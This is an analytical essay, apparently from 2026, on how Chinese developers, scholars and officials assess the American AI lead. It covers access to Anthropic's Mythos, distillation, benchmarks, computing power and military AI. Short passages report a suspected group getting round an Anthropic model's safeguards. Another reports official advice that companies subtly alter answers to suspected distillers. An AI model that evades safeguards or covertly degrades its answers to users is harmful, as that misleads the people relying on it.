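Chinese users could not learn about Claude Mythos Preview by using it, because it was withheld. In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, where the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was hosting a track-two dialogue. This account comes from TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which retells a New York Times report.

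Anthropic refused the request. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it. Chinese think tanks' close ties to the state make this plausible but do not prove that anyone in the government sent the representative to ask.

According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in August that Chinese officials feared Mythos could serve as an offensive cyber weapon. The officials also resented Anthropic for denying China even ordinary use of it. Either motive could explain the request in Singapore, with or without an order from above. With access, Chinese researchers could have measured how often Mythos failed and searched their own country's software for flaws. They could also have distilled the model or used it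 for attacks, so Anthropic had no simple way to allow testing and defensive use without risking distillation and attacks.

It is unknown whether anyone in China has used a Mythos-class model for hacking. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the American government suspected a China-linked group of using a newly discovered way around the safeguards on Anthropic's June model. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

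### What tighter access hides

Both countries restricted access further during 2026. Anthropic began asking some customers for a government identity document and their photograph. The American export-control order of June 12 barred everyone except US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it lasted less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In July, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code after researchers found hidden code in the tool that identified Chinese users, The Next Web (2026) reports. China's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "back door", while Anthropic described the code as an experiment to prevent illicit distillation, according to The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*. But the Chinese warning also offered users the option of upgrading to a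 version without the code, and ChinAI takes this as a sign that officials knew programmers might not want to give Claude up.

Some Chinese users had expected to lose access. In *The AI Industry in Wartime*, guanjiawei describes telling a team early in the year to start using overseas models immediately and not worry about the cost, because the models might be unavailable in three months. The aim was for the team to learn how to work with AI while it still had access. That skill remains useful after an account closes, but knowledge of how good the models are goes out of date with the next release.

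Chinese users and developers who keep their access may see a weaker model than other customers do. Shen (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that when Fable 5's filters flag a question about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the development of frontier models, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Chan told Shen that Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use Fable to speed up their own work. But the American agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable to train Kimi K3, so the filters may have been less effective than Chan expected.

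The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. If companies do this, a Chinese researcher who gets a poor answer will have trouble telling whether the model is weak or the company altered the reply. Filters, altered answers and the models that resellers substitute mostly make American models look less capable than they are, so tighter access is more likely to make Chinese observers underestimate American progress than overestimate it. Large Chinese developers are less prone to this error because, according to the agencies, they already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures. A university researcher with a few hundred queries usually can't do this, and is more likely to publish the results.

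## What Chinese AI developers say about the gap

Chinese developers know how much data, computing power and engineering their own models needed, so they can judge both how good an American model is and how hard it would be to match. They know little more than other Chinese observers about unreleased American models, and most developers have products or shares to sell.

### The January meeting in Beijing

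The most pessimistic public judgements came on January 10, 2026, at a conference Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the success of Chinese open-weight models did not mean China had overtaken the United States. He said the gap might still be widening.

Accounts of Tang's reason differ. In ChinaTalk's translation of the transcript, he says American models are mostly "closed-source" and that Chinese developers are making themselves feel good by competing in open source. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States has many models it has not released to the public.

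Testers can still use closed models through an API, and rankings include their scores. Unreleased models appear in no ranking, so only the version in eWeek explains how the gap could widen without Chinese testers noticing. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) gives a milder version, that the gap "may not have narrowed". Tang did not quantify the gap in any of the three versions.

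At a panel after the speeches, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years (early 2029 to early 2031). Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 per cent and added that even this was very optimistic. Liu quotes him as saying "below 20 percent" in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

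eWeek attributed odds of less than 20 per cent to researchers from several companies, but Lin was the only panellist who gave a number. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology expected China to do especially well in consumer applications. Lin's estimate also concerns who will lead, not how far apart the two countries will be. A Chinese company that stayed three months behind for five years would never lead, but its models would be nearly as good throughout.

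### Computing power, money and risk

Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had one to two orders of magnitude more of it, or 10 to 100 times as much. He also said OpenAI and its American competitors put a huge amount into research for the next generation of models, while serving existing customers used up most of what Alibaba had. The two disadvantages multiply:

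research advantage = total advantage × (American research share ÷ Chinese research share)

If American companies used half their computing power for research and Chinese companies used a fifth, American companies would be using 25 to 250 times as much computing power for research.

Lin's estimate is hard to reconcile with CAICT's figures, in which China has more AI computing capacity than the United States. The most likely explanation is that CAICT counted a lot of capacity that a frontier developer cannot use, such as older chips spread over many sites. Lin's estimate is rougher, but it comes from someone who had to train models with the computing capacity available.

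Yao pointed to China's lack of advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and to its weaker chip software, but he considered a shortage of people willing to take risks even more important. Once somebody has shown that a method works, he said, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. Far fewer work on long-term memory or continual learning, because nobody knows whether these can be made to work. DeepSeek's R1 fits his description, since it nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on Arena months after o1 appeared. If Yao is right, China's lag will be short while developers refine known methods and will grow whenever an American company finds a new one.

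Lin thought scarcity had some advantages, because it forces developers to design their algorithms and hardware together. But he described a missed chance to do this in 2021. Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether language models would still use the Transformer, their standard architecture, in three years, which was how long it took to produce a chip. He would not commit to an answer. The Transformer was still standard in 2026, and Lin regretted not having pushed the designers harder.

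The speakers also thought American companies earned more from good models. Yao imagined an engineer with ten tasks, of which the best model gets nine right and a weaker one five. With the weaker model, the engineer must find and fix five mistakes instead of one, so an employer will pay much more for the better model. But Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for software. Liu adds that Chinese developers have fewer investors to turn to, which pushed Zhipu and MiniMax to list their shares in January, raising $560 million and $620 million respectively.

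### Benchmarks and training rounds

Yao also complained that Chinese developers cared too much about rankings. He said Claude might not come first in programming benchmarks, but everyone knew it was one of the most usable models. According to index.vn, Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer who is now an assistant professor at Peking University, said on the podcast *Into Asia* that every large Chinese technology company had a good model "on paper". But he accused developers of "benchmaxxing", or tuning models to do well on tests. Like Tang, he thought the gap might be growing.

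As his most specific evidence, Zhang said Google could complete a full round of training in three months, while ByteDance probably needed six. A full round includes pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and post-training, which improves its reasoning and teaches it to follow instructions. At those rates, Google would complete four rounds a year and ByteDance two. If every round brought the same improvement and ByteDance started one round behind, it would be five rounds behind after two years.

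In practice, training rounds are not equal, and a slower developer can save effort by copying what worked elsewhere. Zhang's figure for ByteDance is more reliable than his figure for Google because he worked at ByteDance. Other Chinese developers may be faster than ByteDance. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, GLM-5.3 by early October and GLM-5.4 in November, although a new version does not always require a full round of training.

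Zhang also blamed poor data, weaker infrastructure and some companies' reliance on distillation. He described a vicious circle in which people avoid Chinese models for important work because the models are less capable, so developers get too little feedback from demanding work to improve them. Chinese models have many users, but a company learns less about programming from millions of casual conversations than from engineers who give its model difficult code every day.

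### More confident forecasts in June

By June, some industry figures were estimating the gap in days. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports on a technology summit that Hong Kong's stock exchange held in Shenzhen on June 11. Chi Zhang of Alibaba Cloud (not the former ByteDance engineer of the same name) said there that China still lagged in computing power but was only "100 days behind" in frontier models. Zhang knows the technology, but he also has a commercial interest in it, since he runs the company's business with financial firms. Shen does not report which models he was comparing.

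Executives and investors at the summit thought China was ahead in bringing AI applications to ordinary users, but warned that Chinese AI companies looked increasingly overvalued. Both views can be right, since a company can be close to the frontier and still earn too little to justify its share price.

A week later, Tang made the year's best-known forecast in a reply on X. A user had asked Teortaxes, an independent AI researcher, when a Chinese model would reach the level of Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Teortaxes thought China was about seven months behind, and Elon Musk replied "probably" the first quarter of 2027. Tang answered that it "won't take that long".

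Wallstreetcn's *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？”* (2026) noted that Tang had given no date. Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, took him to mean before the end of the year, which is the natural reading of his reply to Musk. ChinaTalk then described the forecast as a Chinese model "on par with Mythos" by that date. Substituting Mythos for Fable matters little for general ability, but more for hacking, which Fable restricts.

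Teortaxes placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, leaving aside the fact that it can't process images, and believed Anthropic's Mythos had reached at least the level of Opus 4.8 by early February. He expected a Chinese model at the full Fable level in November or December. Since he put the gap at seven months, he must have assumed that Anthropic took until April or May to bring Mythos up to that level.

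GLM-5.2 gave Tang some grounds for confidence. It scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8. But on the harder SWE-Marathon it scored only 13, against 26 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 40 on SWE-Marathon when Moonshot tested it a month later using Anthropic's Claude Code software, so GLM-5.2 may have been further behind than the first comparison suggested.

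Zhang Youyu, a Peking University researcher quoted in Cailian Press's *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？* (2026), thought GLM-5.2 could replace leading foreign models in most everyday programming. He believed it was still a technical generation behind in deep mathematical reasoning and in combining knowledge from different fields. Musk similarly said that catching up on benchmarks was relatively easy, but matching a model's "true usefulness" was harder.

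Tang was answering different questions in January and June, so he did not necessarily change his mind. In January he was discussing the overall gap between Chinese and American developers, and the Americans keep improving. In June he was asked when China would match one existing model. He would be right both times if China matches Fable 5 in December but Anthropic has a much better model by then.

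### Kimi K3

On July 16, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company said in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience". It repeated the statement about performance in its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). In an August interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong of Fudan argued that the gap was narrowing, but cited Moonshot's statement about performance as a qualification.

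Moonshot's published scores include these:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | Very long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Long programming tasks | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| APEX-Agents | Professional work by agents | 37.6 | 43.3 | 39.9 |
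| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

K3 beat Fable on about a third of the benchmarks Moonshot reported. On the eight programming benchmarks, it beat Fable on three and GPT-5.6 Sol on six. Moonshot's admission is evidence that programming benchmarks don't measure something its own staff had noticed, since those scores alone might suggest that K3 was better than Sol.

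The comparison also favours K3 slightly. When Fable refused a request in these tests, the older Opus 4.8 could answer instead, so some of Fable's scores may be lower than the underlying model could achieve. Moonshot compared K3 with the product Anthropic sold, which a Chinese model could match without matching Mythos 5.

Users still ranked K3 first in a blind vote on web programming within hours, ahead of every closed model, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks and popular demonstrations might overstate its reliability in real work. Three days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and claimed that it trailed only Claude, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

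K3 casts some doubt on CAICT's view, based partly on Moonshot's K2, that larger models were unlikely to bring a qualitative change soon. K3 is nearly three times as large as K2 and came much closer to the leading American models, but Moonshot also changed the architecture and training, so size was not the only cause. According to genaiassembling's summary of the technical report, Moonshot argued that open-weight developers had neglected size and would fall further behind the best closed models if they kept refining models of about a trillion parameters.

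Moonshot was still short of computing power. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes the company's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying earlier in the year that it did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Moonshot estimates that K3's design uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. That would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to fourfold, or a hundredfold one to fortyfold, if American developers had made no such gains. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers. Lin had described this conflict between research and customers in January.

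### Tang's forecast in early December

Zhipu's next two models left it unclear whether Tang was right. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Z.ai to Rival Anthropic, OpenAI in Coding With New AI Model* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 would help the company close the gap with Fable 5 in programming. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that GLM-5.4, released on November 23, was better at programming and could interpret images. The ability to interpret images removed a weakness that Teortaxes had set aside in June.

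By early October, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have reached Fable 5's general level. K3 was already close to Fable on many benchmarks, and K3.1 Pro scored 10.6 points higher than K3 on TCSExam, a test of theoretical computer science that Moonshot helped to set. But this is only an inference, because Fable 5 was not among the leading models listed for that exam.

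No Chinese model had matched the newest American ones. K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index in December. With less than four weeks of the year left, Tang's forecast was therefore plausible but unproven for the June version of Fable, and clearly unmet for the current one. Tang still saw a gap in his October remarks in China Daily.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

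The size of the future gap depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. In an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process, AI systems would build better ones, which would build better ones still, until progress no longer needed people. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this possibility in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Participants familiar with Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion in that field.

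There is little evidence for this. Field and colleagues quote only one participant on it, a professor from China, who said that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. The professor added that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 agreed to take part, and they counted no Chinese companies as frontier developers.

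Chinese developers' views may also have changed since then. In January 2026, Yao described AI's contribution to its own development as a gradual process that had already begun, citing Claude's work on its own software. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips. In July, Tang told Zhipu's staff about a two-year plan called "Touch High", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). One of the plan's four aims is a model that trains itself entirely. A company can pursue that aim without expecting an intelligence explosion, but these efforts suggest that the developers consider the idea relevant.

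The interviews give some support to Tang's concern about unreleased models. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies to withhold more of their models with advanced programming or research abilities. But in the detailed results, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can do AI research expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

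### What the speakers stood to gain

Li Guangmi closed the January panel by calling for more computing power and capital, so that young Chinese researchers could have three to five years to experiment. Tang's warning of a widening gap supported such requests, and he asked the government to improve conditions for innovation. But Zhipu had just listed its shares, and new shareholders do not usually welcome hearing that the company's American competitors may be pulling away. His judgement is therefore more credible than a similar remark from someone who only wanted state support.

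His June forecast suited Zhipu better. Three weeks later, on July 9, the company sold HK$31.375 billion (about $4 billion) of new shares, according to Zimubang's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). That was seven times what it had raised in January. Tang's letter about "Touch High" came two days after the sale, and Zimubang read it as explaining how Zhipu would spend the money. Investors would have paid more for a company they expected to match Anthropic within months, though the timing does not show that Tang exaggerated.

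Companies rarely gain by telling customers that competitors' products are better, but Moonshot named only two stronger models, so its admission was also a claim to have beaten all the others. It priced K3 accordingly, at $15 per million output tokens when GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. The announcement's remark about user experience is more revealing because it did nothing to justify that price.

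## How university and think tank scholars compare the two countries

Scholars at universities and think tanks usually ask a broader question than developers do. Few of them test models. They compare how the two countries organise, fund and use AI, drawing on policy documents, economic statistics and other people's test results. They are therefore poor judges of how good an American model is, but they can often say more than an engineer about whether an American lead will last and how much it will matter.

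### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu Chuanying, a professor of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote the essay on routes to AGI in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues. He starts with technologists' disagreement over whether AGI requires a new understanding of intelligence or can be reached with larger models, more data and more computing power. Lu thinks both sides neglect the state. AGI research is expensive, nobody knows which method will work or when, and the effects would reach far beyond the companies doing the research. He argues that markets on their own may settle on one technical route too early and put money in the wrong places. He thinks the state can make a long search affordable, politically acceptable and reasonably safe, but should not choose the technology.

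He thinks the United States and China have answered this problem differently:

| | American "model-centred" path | Chinese "general infrastructure" path |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI is | The ultimate goal of technical innovation | A basic capability to build into national development |
| Method | Concentrate resources on ever stronger models | Spread AI through computing networks, data systems and practical uses |
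| Role of the state | Sets strategy, funds basic research and oversees safety, while a few large companies build the technology | Coordinates more actively, builds infrastructure and opens up places to use AI |
| Strengths | Fast breakthroughs, global influence | Stability, control |
| Risks | Dependence on one technical route, disputes over concentrated data and computing power, little room to adjust if progress stalls | Rising coordination costs, uncertain speed of breakthroughs |

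Lu offers a theory of what each country will be good at, but he declines to call either path better. He cites no model scores and does not estimate the gap between the two countries.

Lu's least convincing claim is that the Chinese path leaves room for many technical approaches. Yao Shunyu of Tencent complained in January that Chinese teams reproduce proven methods quickly but few work on unproven ones. State support can keep a dozen developers in business without making any of them try something new. The risk Lu sees for the United States is easier to believe, since the leading American companies are all relying on very large models. But there was little sign in 2026 that this approach was stalling.

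### Has Washington planned for AGI since 2016?

Lu writes that the American government began planning systematically for AGI in 2016 and strengthened that strategy in 2019. The documents he cites only partly support this claim.

The first is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, a body of senior American officials. Its technology committee discussed AGI, but agreed with the consensus among private-sector experts that it was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government's near-term policies should be almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. The committee favoured some research on long-term capabilities, but this falls well short of a plan to build AGI.

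Lu's two documents from 2019 differ in how they treat AGI. President Trump's order of that February, the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), covers research budgets, data, computing resources, technical standards and training, but does not mention AGI. The National Science & Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) calls general-purpose AI a long-term goal and proposes research on it. But that research is one of nine topics under the first of eight strategies, and the Council added that most researchers thought general AI was still decades away.

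The policies of 2025 fit Lu's description better, although he makes them look too continuous. In the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), President Biden argued that building AI in the United States would help keep "powerful future systems" from adversaries. Lu writes that this order relied on the Stargate data centre project, but OpenAI announced Stargate a week later, after Trump had taken office. In July, Trump revoked Biden's order in another White House document on Lu's list, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Both presidents wanted more data centres, but this continuity of purpose concerned infrastructure more than AGI.

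Lu's account of the current American path still holds after these corrections because it rests mainly on what a few large companies are doing. But his history misleadingly suggests that those companies are carrying out a ten-year government plan. A Chinese official who believed this might overestimate how easily Washington could redirect or slow the work.

Lu also applies a stricter test to China, saying that its strategic documents do not explicitly put forward AGI. Yet China's current five-year plan includes seeking pathways to AGI, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a March commentary by Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at the brokerage Yuekai Securities. Chan told Congress in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Both can be true if AGI is one item in a long plan, roughly as it was in the American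 plan of 2019. If its place in that plan was enough to show that Washington was planning for AGI, the same test implies that Beijing is too.

### Cai Cuihong on the gap and American pressure

Cai Cuihong of Fudan said in her August interview with Guancha.cn that Chinese models still trail the most advanced American ones, but that years of restrictions on advanced chips had failed to stop them from approaching the frontier. Her main evidence, Kimi K3, supports this but doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Nobody knows how good K3 would have been if Moonshot, which was short of computing power, had been able to buy all the American chips it wanted. The controls may have delayed Chinese progress by months.

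Asked whether American pressure might make China's AI industry stronger, Cai said it could, but not automatically. She expects costs to rise first. Chinese companies would then try to replace American products, and a different technological ecosystem might eventually take shape. A leap in capability would come only after a long process, if at all. If companies duplicated one another's work or produced poor substitutes, the pressure could entrench the gap.

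She groups China's difficulties into three areas:

- **Core technologies and resources.** Advanced chips are the most obvious bottleneck, including their manufacture, memory, packaging and software. Data standards are inconsistent in fields such as industry and healthcare, and institutions have trouble sharing data. Specialists in chip architecture and basic algorithms take a long time to train.
- **Application and industrialisation.** China has many uses for AI, but not all of them are good ones. In factories, hospitals and finance, systems that work still have to become reliable, and companies must be able to repeat a success elsewhere. Duplicate construction wastes computing power.
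- **Ecosystem and foreign markets.** China produces competitive open-weight models, but it needs more developers building on them. Foreign customers also worry about data security and intellectual property.

Chinese writers usually present application, the second area, as their country's advantage. Cai agrees, but thinks China has yet to turn it into lasting productivity gains.

She sees different constraints on the United States. Power stations and grids take years to build, while models and chips change quickly. Nvidia designs the best AI chips but depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Uncertainty over visas may discourage foreign researchers from staying, and the enormous sums invested in AI may not earn a return. These constraints could slow American developers later, but they do not reduce the current lead of the best American models.

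Cai also warns against dividing Washington into hawks and doves. Republicans worry that early regulation will make the United States lose to China, while Democrats worry that too little regulation will provoke a public backlash that harms innovation. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies focus on worst cases. The Treasury asks whether American capital is helping China and whether sanctions would hurt ordinary business. The Commerce Department has to balance security against lost sales, and the State Department needs allies to go along with any restrictions.

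Cai finds that a Silicon Valley company's position depends mostly on its business. Nvidia wants to keep selling less advanced chips to China, because otherwise Chinese companies will replace them with their own. Anthropic puts more weight on the safety of frontier models and supports strict controls. Meta favours openness, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued against banning Chinese models. Start-ups fear rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Despite these disagreements, she sees a stable consensus that China is America's main competitor in AI.

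Cai's analysis helps show who in America is likely to oppose a given restriction, and so what Chinese companies may still be able to buy. Cai does not argue that the disputes are slowing the development of new models, and the analysis gives Chinese readers little reason to assume that they are.

### How large a lead scholars see

Luo puts the American lead in frontier language models at about seven months, according to the digest in Caixin. He also estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent. This five-to-one ratio falls between CAICT's figures, which put China slightly ahead, and Lin Junyang's estimate of a 10- to 100-fold American advantage.

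Luo expects physical resources to favour China, which generates 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States and refines 91 per cent of the world's rare earths. He thinks American investors could be caught in a bubble if AGI proves hard to sell, and that China could waste money on duplicate infrastructure if its applications do not earn enough to pay for basic research.

Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong takes a similar long view, arguing that the United States leads in advanced chips but that China's energy supply and industrial uses of AI could eventually erode the American position (Chow, *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*). His argument is compatible with a large American lead today, but it depends on that lead not growing faster than China's advantages can take effect.

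Other scholars are less hopeful. Hou Hong of Peking University published an essay in February titled *Why China Is Falling Behind in AI* (Hou, 2026). Zhang Chi, the former ByteDance engineer quoted by index.vn, teaches at the same university and is similarly pessimistic. His opinion on this point deserves more weight than those of most academics because he has worked at a company that trains large models. More electricity would not fix all the weaknesses he described.

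### Military AI

Most of the evidence about which armed forces use AI better is secret. Rankings of commercial models are a poor substitute because military performance also depends on sensors, secure communications, data from exercises and combat, and officers who know when to trust a system.

Qi Haotian of Peking University, who wrote the essay on military AI in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, does not say which country is ahead. He writes that each fears falling behind, so a deployment by one puts pressure on the other to match it. He comes closest to comparing them when he describes their aims. The United States wants to *keep* its advantage on future battlefields, while China intends to basically modernise its forces by 2035 and make them world-class by mid-century. The wording suggests that he thinks the United States started ahead, but it refers to military power in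 general as much as to AI.

Most of Qi's essay is about danger, which he thinks grows with the level of command:

1. In combat units and weapons, AI speeds up intelligence processing, targeting and supply. Competition is most direct here, but the effects of a failure are relatively limited.
2. Across a whole theatre of war, AI combines information from different services and helps commanders choose how to use their forces. Events may then move too fast for people to control, and a chance incident could escalate.
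3. At the strategic level, better surveillance and strike systems could let the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces. The weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them.

Qi describes the nuclear problem in general terms, without saying which country would be weaker. His caution suits an essay meant to encourage talks, since saying China was behind would be embarrassing at home and saying it was ahead would alarm Americans.

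He rejects the usual label of a security dilemma, in which states that want only to be safe frighten one another into arming. He thinks the present situation is worse, because both countries hope that new technology will change the balance in their own favour. Either could win the race and still lose its security.

Qi's main proposal is a channel for quickly exchanging basic facts during an incident involving AI, such as when it happened, which systems it affected and what each side had done to contain it. The two sides would not try to agree on who was to blame. The channel would be useful whichever side had the better AI.

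Chinese defence experts are less diplomatic in their journals. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare and found that defence experts worried about technological obstacles that might keep the Chinese military from benefiting fully from AI. These worries are consistent with a belief that the United States was ahead, but officers who want funding also have a reason to stress obstacles. The review predates the models of 2026, so it doesn't show what these experts think of them.

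### Application or peak capability

Many of these scholars say that a country's success in AI should be judged by how well it uses the technology, not only by how good its best model is. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, argues in *Beyond the AI race* (China Daily, 2026) that the future of AI should be judged not only by benchmark rankings but also by whether AI narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, makes the world more secure and spreads its benefits widely. Luo thinks the long-term winner will be the country that turns AI into economic growth and industrial productivity.

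China does well on many measures of AI application, so a sceptic may suspect that Chinese scholars chose them for that reason. There are good arguments both for that suspicion and for using these measures.

Those who defend the scholars can point out that China's emphasis on application dates, by Lu's account, to the national AI plan of 2017, five years before ChatGPT gave China a reason to look for a more flattering measure. Some Chinese scholars also accept drawbacks that a writer who only wanted to make China look good would be unlikely to accept, such as leaving the hardest discoveries to others. Huang argues in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* that China is better at commercialising inventions than at making them, so its government should create demand for AI and not spend disproportionately on basic research.

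American analysts have reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as obsessed with AGI, and its *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that the idea of a single race oversimplifies both countries' aims. The latter puts the United States ahead in agents and software and China ahead in AI for machines that act in the physical world. JPMorganChase calls the two approaches "different theories of how AI competition is won".

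*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains how wide use could improve Chinese models. Cheap, open-weight models attract users, whose work leads to better versions, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. However, the loop is weakened because people who run a downloaded model on their own computers do not have to send Alibaba any data, so the company learns mainly from what they choose to publish.

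One weakness in the scholars' comparisons is their use of statistics. *消费级人工智能的国际竞争格局* (Cai, 2026), an article on consumer AI in the journal People's Tribune, reports that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population, but gives no equivalent figure for the United States. The Chinese total would be larger even if every American used AI, so it doesn't show which country uses the technology more intensively. The Stanford figure, repeated by The Next Web, that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate has the same problem, because China has far more factories. Many industrial robots also repeat fixed movements without any advanced AI.

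Some scholars also change measures when it suits them. Xiao opens with Kimi K3 as proof of China's rapid advance at the frontier, then asks readers to look beyond frontier models but gives no data on the alternatives. The essay mentions China's promise of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, but this does not show that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed. China's leading developers are still trying to match Claude, and many Chinese programmers go to considerable trouble to use it, so they evidently think the quality of the best model matters.

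Cai writes in her article that once a model is good enough for consumers, further improvements rapidly lose influence over which product they choose. Distribution then matters more, and Chinese companies can add AI to video, shopping and payment apps that hundreds of millions of people already use. But she concedes that this success does little to stimulate basic innovation and is hard to repeat abroad, where Chinese companies lack such dominant apps.

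Cai's claim about consumers is plausible for someone who wants a recipe or a short summary. It is much less plausible for engineers, whose employers, as Yao argued, will pay far more for a better model. Cai is writing about casual users and Zhang Chi was talking about demanding work, which may also explain why she describes a circle in which heavy use improves Chinese products while he describes one that holds Chinese models back.

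Whether application can make up for a weaker model depends on the task. For ordinary work, a rough formula is:

total benefit = share of companies using AI × average benefit to each user

A country with a weaker AI model can gain more from AI if more of its companies use it. As a hypothetical example, the best American model is worth 10 units to each company that uses it, and the best Chinese model is worth 8. If 40 per cent of American companies and 60 per cent of Chinese companies use AI, the United States gains an average of 4 units across all its companies and China gains 4.8.

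But some tasks need a minimum level of ability. If only a model with an ability of at least 9 can find a certain kind of software flaw or run useful AI experiments, China gets nothing from its model on those tasks, however many companies use it. If such a model also helps build its successor, the American lead will grow while China is still introducing the previous generation in its factories.

The scholars' emphasis on application is most convincing for manufacturing, services and consumer products, and least convincing for cyberattacks and AI research, where having the best models may matter most. Cai and Luo both ask whether AI raises productivity, a standard that China could fail to meet, but neither gives a figure for how much AI has raised it in either country.

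## What officials and Party publications say about American AI

Chinese officials rarely say how far ahead they think American AI is. Their speeches and articles are still useful evidence, because some of the writers see secret reports and because lower officials, state companies and editors treat the texts as a guide to policy. In 2026 the writers often expressed confidence about the overall gap but concern about particular American models.

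### How to read a Party text

An article's weight depends on who wrote it and where it appeared. A speech by Xi Jinping outranks everything else. Articles signed by a minister or the head of an official institute come next, though well below, and they carry the most weight in the print edition of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. Commentaries on Qiushi's website and journalists' articles in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, carry less. China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so its October report that the gap had fallen to a record low is better evidence of how China wants to look abroad than of what its leaders believe.

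Party publications often use pen names for articles that express an institution's view. Qiushi's November essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") is by "Qing Yuan", and the journal gives no post or employer for that name. If it is a pen name, the essay probably gives the view of the journal's editors.

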